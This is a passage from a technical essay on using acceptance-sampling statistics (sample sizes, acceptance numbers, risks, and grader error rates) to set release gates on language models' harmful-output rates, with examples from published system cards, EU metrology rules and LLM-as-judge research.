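| 4 (fails) | 43% | 92% |

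A model that barely passes is more likely bad than good if most candidates are bad, and one that barely fails is more likely good than bad if most candidates are good. So if accepting a bad model and rejecting a good one are equally serious mistakes, a developer with a poor record should face a lower acceptance number than one with a good record.

Truett would object to reading the count this way, and advises testers to conclude nothing from a sampling plan beyond accept or reject. Göb and colleagues regard that restriction as a relic of the 1940s and want the standards to include these probabilities. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone has a defensible estimate, before the test, of how good the candidates are. Testers need that estimate to calculate from the count how likely a model is to be bad.

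Real candidates can also have more than two possible harmful-output rates. Göb and colleagues describe prior knowledge of the rate with a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. After y harmful outputs in n uses, the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters a + y and b + n − y. For processes with few defects, they suggest setting a to 1, which makes low rates the most likely, and choosing b to match an expected average rate.

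Suppose a developer's models have an average harmful-output rate of 0.2%, which makes b 499. Before the test, a new model has an 8% chance of being above 0.5% and a 61% chance of being above 0.1%. Among models that pass the running plan, only 0.4% are above 0.5%, so the plan is good at removing very bad models. But 46% of the models that pass are still above 0.1%, the agreed acceptable rate.

These percentages are only as reliable as the average used to calculate them. According to Göb and colleagues, the parameters should come from accumulated inspection data or, where there isn't enough, from a careful procedure for collecting expert opinion. They also assume a stable production process. An AI developer has a few past models, each made by a different process, and an interest in believing that the next one is good. So β is the better number to write into a rule, because calculating it doesn't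 require an assumed average. Publishing the count as well would let outsiders recalculate the percentages with an average they find credible.

### Several kinds of harm at once

When each kind of harm has its own gate, the developer normally releases the model only if it passes all of them. Twenty independent gates, each with a producer's risk of 5%, therefore reject 64% of models that are at the acceptable rate for every kind of harm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

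The consumer's risk needs no such correction. A model with a harassment rate of 0.5%, for example, has a 10% chance of passing the harassment gate, and the other 19 gates can only lower its chance of release. If its rate is 0.1% in every other category and the results are independent, that chance falls to 3.8%. The 10% cap holds even if the results are strongly related, because passing every gate can't be more likely than passing one.

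A developer concerned about the 64% might propose releasing a model even if it fails one gate. This would break the guarantee, because the failed gate may be the one that detected the problem. The model with the harassment problem would then be released 42% of the time instead of 3.8%.

It is better to make each gate less likely to fail a good model. Dividing the 5% among 20 gates gives each a producer's risk of 0.25%, which keeps the overall risk at or below 5% even if the results are not independent. With the consumer's risk still at 10%, each gate then needs about 2,600 uses and an acceptance number of 8. If graders check each output against all 20 definitions, every gate can use the same sample, so the number of outputs to collect only doubles.

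The rates also need to be divided among the categories. A model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1% in each of 20 categories produces a harmful output in 2% of its uses, if no output falls into two categories. Each category's gate would usually pass this model, although 2% may be far more than the developer would accept in total. The developer can split a total limit among the categories or add a gate on the combined rate.

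### What developers publish

Leading developers publish rates of harmful behavior, but publishing a rate does not set a limit for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions before the current 5.2, covers single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's response was harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time with the prompt that Anthropic's own chat service uses. Anthropic gives margins of error of 0.73 and 0.08 percentage points for these results, but no rate that would have blocked the release, number of prompts, α or β. It refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, for most of its methods.

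With the system prompt, the harmful rate was 0.47%, close to the running plan's rejectable rate. The resemblance means little, because every prompt in the test was a harmful request and the test left out some of the live product's safeguards. Without a system prompt, the model did worse than all four earlier models in the comparison. Anthropic released it anyway, explaining that its grading was deliberately conservative and that the system prompt substantially reduced the problem. The company evidently weighed a worse result on this test as one factor in the decision rather than treating it as an automatic bar to release.

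Anthropic does publish a sample size for conversations designed to draw the model into influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. That sample is large enough to find frequent failures but too small to apply limits like the running plan's. Even if all 160 conversations were independent, a model that fails in 0.5% of such conversations would have a 45% chance of showing no failures in the sample, and a model that fails in 0.1% would have an 85% chance.

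OpenAI's announcements for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rely on comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards), up from 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but readers can't tell from it how low a refusal rate would have led OpenAI to hold Astra back.

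Both companies use thresholds for the gravest risks, but these concern what a model can do rather than how often it does harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the newest model hadn't reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher test result would have crossed the line. Mowshowitz wrote that such judgments are ultimately "a function of vibes", but that they lead to good decisions most of the time.

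Anthropic describes how it meets the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator adding a harmful-output gate to such legal duties would have to publish both rates, both risks and a definition of the uses to sample. If it published only a maximum rate, each developer could choose its own sample size and acceptance number, and so determine the public's chance of getting a bad model.

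## Calculating the sample size and acceptance number

Once testers have chosen the two rates and the two risks, they can calculate the sample size and acceptance number. Rates of 0.1% and 0.5% with risks of 5% and 10% give a sample of about 1,336 uses with at most three harmful outputs allowed. The calculation is worth working through by hand once because it shows why the limit is three and what testers lose by choosing a smaller sample or a limit of zero.

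### The chance of passing

A model passes if the sample contains 0, 1, 2 or any other number of harmful outputs up to c. Its chance of passing is therefore the sum of the chances of those counts, which is the binomial formula behind the Type B curve:

Pa(p) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from 0 to c.

Pa(p) is the probability of acceptance when the true harmful-output rate is p. In each term, pᵏ is the chance that k particular outputs are all harmful, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that the other n − k are all harmless. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from the n sampled.

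For the running plan and a model at the rejectable rate of 0.5%, the sum has four terms:

- No harmful outputs: 0.12%
- One: 0.83%
- Two: 2.78%
- Three: 6.21%

The total is 9.95%, just under the 10% limit. More than half of it comes from the last term, so when a model at this rate passes, its sample usually contains exactly three harmful outputs.

When p is small and n is large, a simpler formula, the Poisson approximation, gives almost the same result:

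Pa(p) ≈ Σ e⁻ⁿᵖ × (np)ᵏ / k!, with k again running from 0 to c.

Here n and p appear only as the product np, the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. All plans with the same c therefore have nearly the same OC curve, stretched or squeezed along the axis of true rates. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3, which passes a lot with 7% defective about half the time. The expected number of defective items in that sample is 52 × 0.07 = 3.64. The running plan has the same expected count at a harmful-output rate of 0.27%, so it also passes a model with that rate about half the time.

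The Poisson approximation to the binomial is good enough for planning. Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, calculated minimum sample sizes with both formulas for limits of 1% and 7%. For acceptance numbers from 0 to 5, the results never differed by more than two items. For the running plan, the Poisson formula gives 1,337 uses and the binomial formula gives 1,335.

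### Searching for the plan

The plan has to meet two conditions:

- Pa(p1) ≥ 1 − α, so that a model at the acceptable rate usually passes.
- Pa(p2) ≤ β, so that a model at the rejectable rate seldom does.

NIST writes both inequalities as equations and notes that they have no simple, direct solution. Because n and c must be whole numbers, the equations rarely have an exact solution, so the practical method is to search for the smallest plan that satisfies both inequalities.

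If c stays fixed while n grows, every model becomes more likely to fail, whether it is good or bad, because each additional output is another chance to exceed the limit. The consumer's risk therefore sets a minimum sample size and the producer's risk sets a maximum. The search looks for the first c at which the minimum no longer exceeds the maximum. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, use acceptance sampling to check the labels in machine-learning datasets, and they take the search from work by Guenther in 1969 and Meeker in 1975. In the terms used here, it goes as follows:

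1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest n at which a model at p1 still passes with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Find the smallest n at which a model at p2 passes with probability at most β.
4. If the smallest n is no larger than the largest n, stop. The plan is the smallest n together with the current c.
5. Otherwise, raise c by one and return to step 2.

For the running example, the search stops on the fourth round:

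| Harmful outputs allowed (c) | Smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk to 10% | Largest n that keeps the producer's risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 51 |
| 1 | 777 | 355 |
| 2 | 1,063 | 818 |
| 3 | 1,335 | 1,367 |

With no harmful outputs allowed (c = 0), testers would need at least 460 uses to protect the public and no more than 51 to protect the developer. Allowing more harmful outputs reduces the ratio of the minimum to the maximum, from 9 at c = 0 to 2.2 at c = 1 and 1.3 at c = 2, because chance variation is proportionally smaller for larger counts. At c = 3, any sample size from 1,335 to 1,367 uses meets both requirements.

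The acceptance number depends almost entirely on the ratio p2/p1. Grubbs published a table in 1949, reproduced in *Acceptance Sampling*, of the smallest ratio that each acceptance number can handle at risks of 5% and 10%. This ratio is about 45 for c = 0, 10.96 for c = 1, 6.50 for c = 2 and 4.89 for c = 3. The running plan's ratio is 5, which is too small for c = 2 and only just large enough for c = 3. Lowering the rejectable rate slightly, to 0.48%, would require c = 4 and about 1,660 uses, a quarter more than the running plan needs.

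According to the same table, a plan with c = 3 passes a model 10% of the time when the expected count is 6.68. Dividing 6.68 by 0.005 gives 1,336, the running plan's sample size. This is one more than the exact minimum because the table uses the Poisson approximation.

*Acceptance Sampling* advises choosing the acceptance number, c, whose listed ratio of rejectable to acceptable rate is nearest the required one, but this can produce a plan that exceeds a risk limit. In its example, the acceptable rate is 1% and the rejectable rate is 8%, so the required ratio is 8, which lies between the listed ratios for c = 1 and c = 2. Both plans it tries with c = 1 exceed a limit, as one rejects 9% of lots at the acceptable rate and the other accepts 21% of lots at the rejectable rate. The safe rule is to take the smallest c whose listed ratio is no higher than the required one, which here is c = 2.

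Testers can choose any n within the permitted range. In the same example, samples of 67 and 82 both work with c = 2. Using 82 instead of 67 lowers the consumer's risk from 10% to 4% but raises the producer's risk from 3% to 5%. The choice makes much less difference in the running plan, where increasing n from 1,336 uses to 1,367 lowers the consumer's risk only from 9.9% to 9.0%.

The spare room is still useful because some outputs get lost. If a server fault destroys 20 of the 1,336 outputs and the testers keep c at 3, the consumer's risk rises to about 10.6%, slightly over the limit. They can avoid this by planning for 1,360 outputs from the start.

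### Software

Kiermeier (2008), in *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans*, describes AcceptanceSampling, a free R package. Its `find.plan` function starts at n = 1 and increases the sample size until both conditions hold. For the running example, the command is `find.plan(PRP=c(0.001, 0.95), CRP=c(0.005, 0.10), type="binom")`. The second number in each pair is a probability of acceptance, so the user enters a producer's risk of 5% as 0.95 but a consumer's risk of 10% as 0.10. Klie and colleagues provide an open Python package, and *Methods and formulas for Attributes Acceptance Sampling* gives the equations that Minitab's commercial software solves.

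An easy mistake is to switch between the formulas for a finite lot and a continuing process when designing and checking a plan. *Attribute Sampling Plans* uses `find.plan` to design a plan for a lot of 500, then checks it with a function that assumes a continuing process by default. The plan fails the check, with a consumer's risk of 20.3% against a limit of 20%. For a language model, the binomial setting, which assumes a continuing process, is right for both steps.

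A spreadsheet is enough to check somebody else's plan. In most spreadsheet programs, `BINOM.DIST(3, 1336, 0.005, TRUE)` returns the consumer's risk for the plan in the running example, and changing 0.005 to another rate gives another point on the OC curve.

### Between the two rates

The table below gives a model's chance of passing the running plan at seven true harmful-output rates. The last column is for a zero-acceptance plan with the same consumer's risk.

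| True harmful-output rate | Harmful outputs expected in 1,336 uses | Passes with n = 1,336, c = 3 | Passes with n = 460, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.7 | 99.5% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 95% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2.7 | 72% | 40% |
| 0.3% | 4.0 | 43% | 25% |
| 0.4% | 5.3 | 22% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 13.4 | under 0.1% | 1% |

The running plan is reliable at the top and bottom of this table, but in between, the result depends heavily on which uses happen to be drawn. If two laboratories each draw their own 1,336 uses and test the same model, whose true rate is 0.3%, they will reach opposite verdicts 49% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. At a true rate of 0.2%, they will disagree 40% of the time.

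Klie and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with real data. They took a dataset of film reviews in which 2.01% of the labels were wrong and tested it 1,000 times against an acceptable rate of 1% and a rejectable rate of 3%. Some samples passed and others failed, a result they called inconclusive. A news dataset with errors in 6.42% of its sentences, well above the rejectable rate, failed almost every time.

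They call the range between the two rates the indifference zone, and they assume that quality within it is good enough to accept. That is reasonable for labels, where a few extra errors usually do limited damage. The assumption is harder to justify for a model used a million times a day, because an increase from 0.2% to 0.4% adds 2,000 harmful outputs a day, which the public would probably care about.

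The middle range also matters because real models can fall in it. GPT-5.4's combined rate for disallowed content in real traffic was 0.31%. If most of a developer's candidates are between 0.2% and 0.4%, the gate will stop many and release many, and the better ones will be only modestly more likely to pass.

### Allowing no harmful outputs

A gate that releases a model after seeing three harmful outputs is hard to defend in public. Allowing none sounds stricter, and it makes the formula very simple, because only the term for k = 0 remains:

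Pa(p) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

To hold the consumer's risk to 10% at a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, testers need 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.10, which gives n = 460. This sample is about a third the size of the running plan's and gives the same protection at the rejectable rate.

The smaller sample raises the developer's risk of having an acceptable model rejected. A model at the acceptable rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of producing 460 harmless outputs in a row, so the plan rejects 37% of such models. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need a rate of about 0.011%, about one-ninth of the agreed acceptable rate. Kiermeier gives a similar factory example. A sample of 20 with no defectives allowed easily meets the consumer's limit at 15% defective, but it accepts lots with 5% defective only 36% of the time, against a target of 95%. A plan that meets both targets needs a sample of 80 and allows seven defectives.

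In the table, the zero-acceptance plan passes fewer models than the running plan at every harmful-output rate below 0.5% and more at every rate above it. A model with a 1% rate is about thirteen times as likely to pass under the zero-acceptance plan. A small sample with a limit of zero therefore stops more of the mediocre models but misses more of the very bad ones. Someone who cares only about the public might still prefer this plan because it stops more mediocre models, but it is the worse choice if the worst models are the main worry.

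Keeping all 1,336 uses and lowering the limit to zero would make the plan stricter at every harmful-output rate. A model at 0.5% would pass only 0.1% of the time, but the plan would reject 74% of models at the acceptable rate. A developer that wants a plan this strict should lower the acceptable rate to one that the plan usually passes, and find out whether it can build a model that good.

Zero-acceptance plans make most sense for harms so serious that a single case in the sample would stop the release even if the plan allowed it. The acceptable rate for such harms is close to zero, so a model that meets it rarely fails the test.

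### The rule of three

The formula for zero-acceptance plans also shows how much testers can conclude from a sample with no harmful outputs. Suppose they want to exclude any rate at which such a clean sample would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This gives the rule of three, under which the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harmful-output rate is about 3/n if all n sampled outputs are harmless.

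Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or zero complications in their series of keyhole operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 patients. It gives a limit of 10% for 30 patients, where the exact limit is 9.5%, and 30% for 10 patients, where the exact limit is 26%, so it errs on the cautious side for small samples.

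By the rule of three, even a perfect result on Anthropic's 160 test conversations about influence operations would have excluded only rates above about 1.9%, assuming that the conversations were independent. Excluding rates above 0.5% takes about 600 harmless outputs. The zero-acceptance plan needs only 460 because it uses a 10% risk instead of the rule's 5%, which makes the number to divide by n 2.3 instead of 3.

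Similar numbers exist for samples that contain some harmful outputs. At a 10% risk, they are 3.89 for one harmful output, 5.32 for two, 6.68 for three and 7.99 for four. With 1,336 uses, the upper limits are:

| Harmful outputs found in 1,336 uses | Upper limit on the rate, at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 0.29% |
| 2 | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.50% |
| 4 | 0.60% |

The 90% upper limit on the harmful-output rate reaches the rejectable rate of 0.5% at exactly three harmful outputs, so the running plan is equivalent to releasing a model only if that limit is no higher than 0.5%. This version may be easier to explain to a board or a regulator. As with the consumer's risk, the 90% is not the probability that a passing model is good.

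### What makes the sample grow

Dividing both rates by ten leaves the acceptance number c unchanged and multiplies the sample size n by about ten, as between the factory plan and the running plan. Rates of 0.01% and 0.05% therefore need a sample of about 13,400 uses at the same two risks. For rates below one in 10,000, the samples soon become too large to grade.

Moving the two rates closer together is more expensive. With the rejectable rate fixed at 0.5% and the same two risks, the plans are:

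| Acceptable rate (p1) | Acceptance number (c) | Sample size (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 460 |
| 0.05% | 2 | 1,063 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,335 |
| 0.2% | 10 | about 3,080 |
| 0.3% | 33 | about 8,330 |
| 0.4% | about 170 | about 38,000 |

Raising the acceptable rate from 0.3% to 0.4% halves its distance to the rejectable rate and more than quadruples the required sample size, n. The difference between the expected counts of harmful outputs at the two rates grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in each count grows only with the square root of n. Testers therefore need roughly four times as many outputs when the gap between the rates is halved.

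A zero-acceptance plan with 460 uses (first row) is fair to both sides if the developer's good models have a harmful-output rate of 0.01%. It is unfair in the running example because the acceptable rate there is 0.1%.

A developer could instead estimate the rate directly, without choosing p1 and p2, but that often takes more grading. For the news sentences, Klie and colleagues found that a single-sampling plan with strict limits needed 585 sentences, while estimating the error rate to within one percentage point needed 803 or 1,389, depending on the rate they assumed in advance. The plan doesn't always need fewer labels. With looser limits on the film reviews, it needed 305, and the estimate needed either 260 or 501. At rates as low as a release gate uses, a precise estimate needs a large sample. Measuring a rate of about 0.3% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly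 11,500 outputs.

Sequential plans, which grade outputs one at a time and stop as soon as the result is clear, can reduce the average number of outputs graded.

### A regulator's version

In European law, the Measuring Instruments Directive already contains a rule of this kind for products such as electricity meters, taximeters and weighing machines. Two of its approval procedures, modules F and F1, allow an inspection body to test a random sample from a lot. The directive specifies two points on the OC curve: a 95% probability of acceptance with less than 1% of instruments failing to conform, and a 5% probability with less than 7%. It doesn't make clear whether 95% is a minimum or a maximum.

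In its advisory *Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018), WELMEC, a cooperation between Europe's legal metrology authorities, chose the reading that requires the OC curve to pass to the left of both points. At the 7% point, this is an ordinary cap on the consumer's risk. At the 1% point, a lot with exactly 1% defective must pass less than 95% of the time, so the producer's risk must exceed 5% and has no maximum.

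Under this reading, a plan can be very hard on producers and still comply. The guide took its plans from ISO 2859-1, and the smallest tests 50 instruments and allows no defectives. Müller calculated that it rejects 39.5% of lots with 1% defective. To pass 95% of the time, a producer would need a defect rate of 0.103%, about a tenth of the directive's limit. Müller accepted WELMEC's reading for the calculation but looked for plans close to both points, and preferred a sample of 88 with two defectives allowed.

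Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, then rejected the reading itself. One of their objections is that it can forbid a complete inspection. Suppose an inspector tests every instrument in a lot of 100 and accepts the lot if no more than one is defective. This plan never makes a mistake, but WELMEC's condition rules it out because it accepts a lot with exactly 1% defective every time, which is more than 95% of the time. They propose capping both risks at 5%, and their preferred plan for large lots uses a sample of 109 and allows up to three defectives.

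| Sample size and acceptance number | Rejects lots with 1% defective | Accepts lots with 7% defective |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 0 | 39.5% | 2.7% |
| 42, 0 | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| 66, 1 | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| 88, 2 | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| 109, 3 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Four of these five plans give buyers almost the same protection at 7%. They differ in how often they reject a producer's lot at the 1% limit, and testing 67 more instruments reduces that rate from 34.4% to 2.4%. The search procedure moves from a sample of 88 to one of 109 because no plan that allows two defectives (c = 2) can cap both the producer's and the consumer's risk at 5%. Capping the producer's risk needs a sample of at most 82, and capping the consumer's risk needs at least 88.

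A rule for language models could avoid the ambiguity with a few more words. Klauenberg and colleagues suggest that the directive should require "a probability of acceptance of no less than 95%" at 1% defective or better, and no more than 5% at 7% defective or worse. A regulator may have good reasons to want a harmful-output rate one-tenth of the published acceptable rate, but it should then publish the lower rate so that developers know what they have to build and the public can see what is required to pass the test.

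## Grading the outputs when the grader makes mistakes

The running plan's risks of 5% and 10% assume that every label is correct. But the grader, whether a person or another language model, will miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. Developers still have a strong financial reason to use a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching from human reviewers to a language model at Pinterest cut the cost per label by about 95%.

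Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs it flags. Graders differ in which mistake they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the Grok, Gemini and Fanar graders missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. One grader's safety filter also blocked it from judging some answers, disproportionately the bad ones. Testers should count a refusal to grade as a flag, because dropping those outputs would remove harmful ones from the sample.

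### The rate the plan sees

If a share p of outputs is harmful, the grader correctly flags TPR × p of all outputs. It also wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p). Adding the two gives the apparent rate:

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

The plan counts flags, so its chance of passing a model depends on q and not on p. Putting q into the binomial formula with n = 1,336 and c = 3 gives:

| TPR | FPR | Producer's risk (true rate 0.1%) | Consumer's risk (true rate 0.5%) |
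|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 0% | 2% | 22% |
| 50% | 0% | under 1% | 57% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 22% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 51% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A grader that misses some harmful outputs but never flags harmless ones makes the gate lenient. With a TPR of 80%, a model with a true harmful-output rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of 0.4%, and its chance of passing more than doubles. If the grader also has an FPR of 0.2%, the gate becomes too strict, and about half of the models at the acceptable rate fail. A model that never produces harmful outputs would fail 28% of the time with this grader, and 99.9% of the time if the FPR were 1%.

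In the fourth row, the misses and false flags almost exactly cancel at a true rate of 0.5%. A tester who checked only the consumer's risk would think the grader was perfect, even though the producer's risk has more than quadrupled.

False flags matter so much because nearly all outputs are harmless. If a model's harmful-output rate is 0.1%, 1,336 uses produce one or two harmful outputs and about 1,335 harmless ones. A grader with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.2% then makes about 1.1 correct flags and 2.7 false ones. Missed harmful outputs can lower the apparent rate by at most the true rate, but false flags can raise it by much more. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same imbalance in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* for estimates that rely on assumed values of TPR and FPR. For small errors of equal size, the effect of the TPR error and the effect of the FPR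 error are in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is the true rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, an error of one percentage point in the FPR therefore shifts the estimate about 200 times as much as the same error in the TPR.

### If the grader's error rates were known

Testers who knew the grader's miss and false-flag rates could design the plan around the apparent harmful-output rates. If the grader's only errors are misses, a larger sample is enough to correct for them. With a TPR of 80% and no false flags, both apparent rates are a fifth lower than the true rates, so a sample of 1,670 with the same acceptance number restores the original risks.

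False flags increase the required sample size more because they bring the two apparent rates closer together. With a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a model with a true rate of 0.1% appears to be at 0.28%, and one with a true rate of 0.5% appears to be at 0.60%. The ratio between the rates falls from 5 to 2.1, and the plan needs about 3,550 uses and an acceptance number of 15.

This larger plan is sensitive to small errors in the assumed FPR. If the FPR is actually 0.1%, the consumer's risk is about 31% instead of 10%, because harmful outputs can use up the allowance meant for false flags. If the FPR is 0.3%, the producer's risk rises from 5% to 28%. The testers therefore have to know the FPR to within much less than a tenth of a percentage point. Measuring an FPR of 0.2% to within even 0.1 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,700 human-labeled harmless outputs, which is enough labels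 to run the original plan by hand five times.

The same problem affects the usual correction for a measured rate, which solves the formula above for p:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to language-model graders, with error rates estimated from outputs that humans have also labeled. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest apply it only when the FPR reaches roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias gets close to the smallest change they want to detect. They also note that estimating a small FPR precisely requires many confirmed harmless items. For models between the running plan's two rates, an FPR of just 0.01% to 0.05% would meet the first condition, so a release gate would almost always need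 the correction.

### Estimating the grader's errors from a small human sample

Feng and colleagues offer the most direct method for certifying a model with an imperfect grader. Recall that their α is the tolerated failure rate, p2, and their ζ is the consumer's risk, β. The procedure is:

1. Humans label a small random sample of outputs, the calibration set. The grader labels the same outputs, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
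2. The testers convert the tolerance into an apparent rate, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. The grader alone labels a much larger sample.
4. The model passes if the share of flags in the large sample is below a cutoff somewhat lower than α′.

The cutoff is

α′ + z × √[ α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ],

where N is the size of the large sample, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set, and z is −1.645 if ζ is 5%. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error in the count of flags. The other two are the uncertainty about TPR and FPR, so a smaller calibration set produces a stricter cutoff.

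Their main settings are a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. Suppose 25 of the 100 outputs are harmful, and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Then α′ is 30% and the cutoff is 25.0%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. A test on the 100 human labels alone would have its cutoff at 17.9%. If the testers knew the grader's error rates exactly, the cutoff would correspond to a true failure rate of 24.1%. So, measured as a true failure rate, the 10,000 extra labels raise the cutoff by about one percentage point, and uncertainty about the grader's error rates lowers it by more than five. Feng and colleagues call the second difference the oracle gap and prove that it never closes with a finite calibration set, however many outputs the grader labels.

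Using the grader can even be worse than ignoring it. With large samples, their method beats human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ],

where p is the model's true failure rate. A good enough grader always meets this condition, but how good it has to be depends heavily on the rates:

| | Tolerance 25%, true rate 15% | Tolerance 0.5%, true rate 0.1% |
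|---|---|---|
| Lowest useful TPR, if the FPR is 0% | 77% | 96% |
| Highest useful FPR, if the TPR is 100% | 16% | 0.1% |

The experiments support the method at high failure rates. Two of the three datasets, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, contain online comments, and a failure means that a small language model misjudged whether a comment was toxic. Only the third, SafeRLHF, covers harmful outputs, which are unsafe answers from an older model, Alpaca-7B. In 1,000 repetitions of each test, the method kept wrongful certifications to about 5%. It certified more of the good models than human labels alone when the grader was capable, and fewer when the grader was poor. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the grader's labels to adjust the human estimate without modeling TPR and FPR, often did better still. No practical method matched a test given the grader's exact TPR and FPR.

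### Below 1%, the calibration set runs out of harm

The experiments on real data included tolerances as low as 1%, but they provide little evidence about a strict release gate. Each tested model had a fixed failure rate, and one classifier was wrong on 41% of the Hate Speech comments. Refusing to certify such a model at a tolerance of 1% is easy compared with judging a model whose failure rate is close to a low tolerance.

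At a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, a calibration set of 100 outputs has a 61% chance of containing nothing harmful, which makes the TPR estimate zero divided by zero. A set of 600 contains three harmful outputs on average. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. It has a 51% chance of flagging all three, in which case the estimated TPR is 100%, its term drops out of the formula, and the method treats the grader as perfect. With 10,000 grader labels, the method then certifies a model that gets 38 flags or fewer. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.5% gets 40 on average, so it passes about 42% of the time. Averaged over the possible results for those three outputs, the chance of wrongful certification is about 21%, four times the nominal 5%.

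The guarantee is approximate, although the paper describes it as finite-sample and strict. The theorem caps the risk at ζ plus a remainder that shrinks as N, n₁ and n₀ grow, but it doesn't specify how large the remainder can be. The proof relies on the Berry–Esseen inequality, which limits how far the distribution of an average can stray from the normal curve. With three harmful outputs in the calibration set, that limit is too loose to be useful, so the guarantee is weakest at the rates a release gate would use. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial limits instead.

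The theorem also states the guarantee for a given calibration set, although the proof averages over the sets the testers might have drawn. With an unlucky set, testers can badly misjudge the grader. In one of the paper's examples, a sample of 25 comments gave an estimated FPR of 53% for the grader, while three other samples gave estimates of 0% to 16%. Because the high estimate implied many false flags, the method certified a classifier that was wrong 41% of the time, above the limit of 30%.

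More human labels would help, but the method would then need more of them than the 1,336 it takes for humans to grade the running plan's whole sample. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.2%, the method's variance formula implies that meeting the plan's two risks takes roughly 5,000 human labels, even with unlimited labels from the grader. If the testers knew the TPR exactly, they would still need about 1,660 human labels to estimate the FPR precisely enough.

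Testers could add harmful outputs from elsewhere, such as earlier models' failures, to the calibration set. That makes the TPR easier to estimate, but the estimate may not apply to the new model. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a mismatch between calibration and test responses can introduce bias that the paper's own diagnostic checks would miss. Testers could also restrict TPR and FPR to plausible ranges. Shen and colleagues found that ranges derived from the human labels reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also sorted outputs by the grader's confidence. This helps when estimating a rate, though it adds a small bias. Feng and colleagues note that a wrong range can make a gate more likely to certify a bad model.

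### Asking the same grader ten times

A cheaper method is to run the grader several times on each output and take the majority vote, but a grader that misgrades an output once will probably misgrade it again. If its mistakes were independent, a grader that is right 80% of the time would give a correct majority of nine votes 98% of the time.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how often this happens. They asked seven open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, ten times per answer and with three different prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all. They then calculated the intraclass correlation ρ, which here is the resemblance between two votes on the same answer beyond what the true label explains. The number of independent votes that N votes are worth is

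N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

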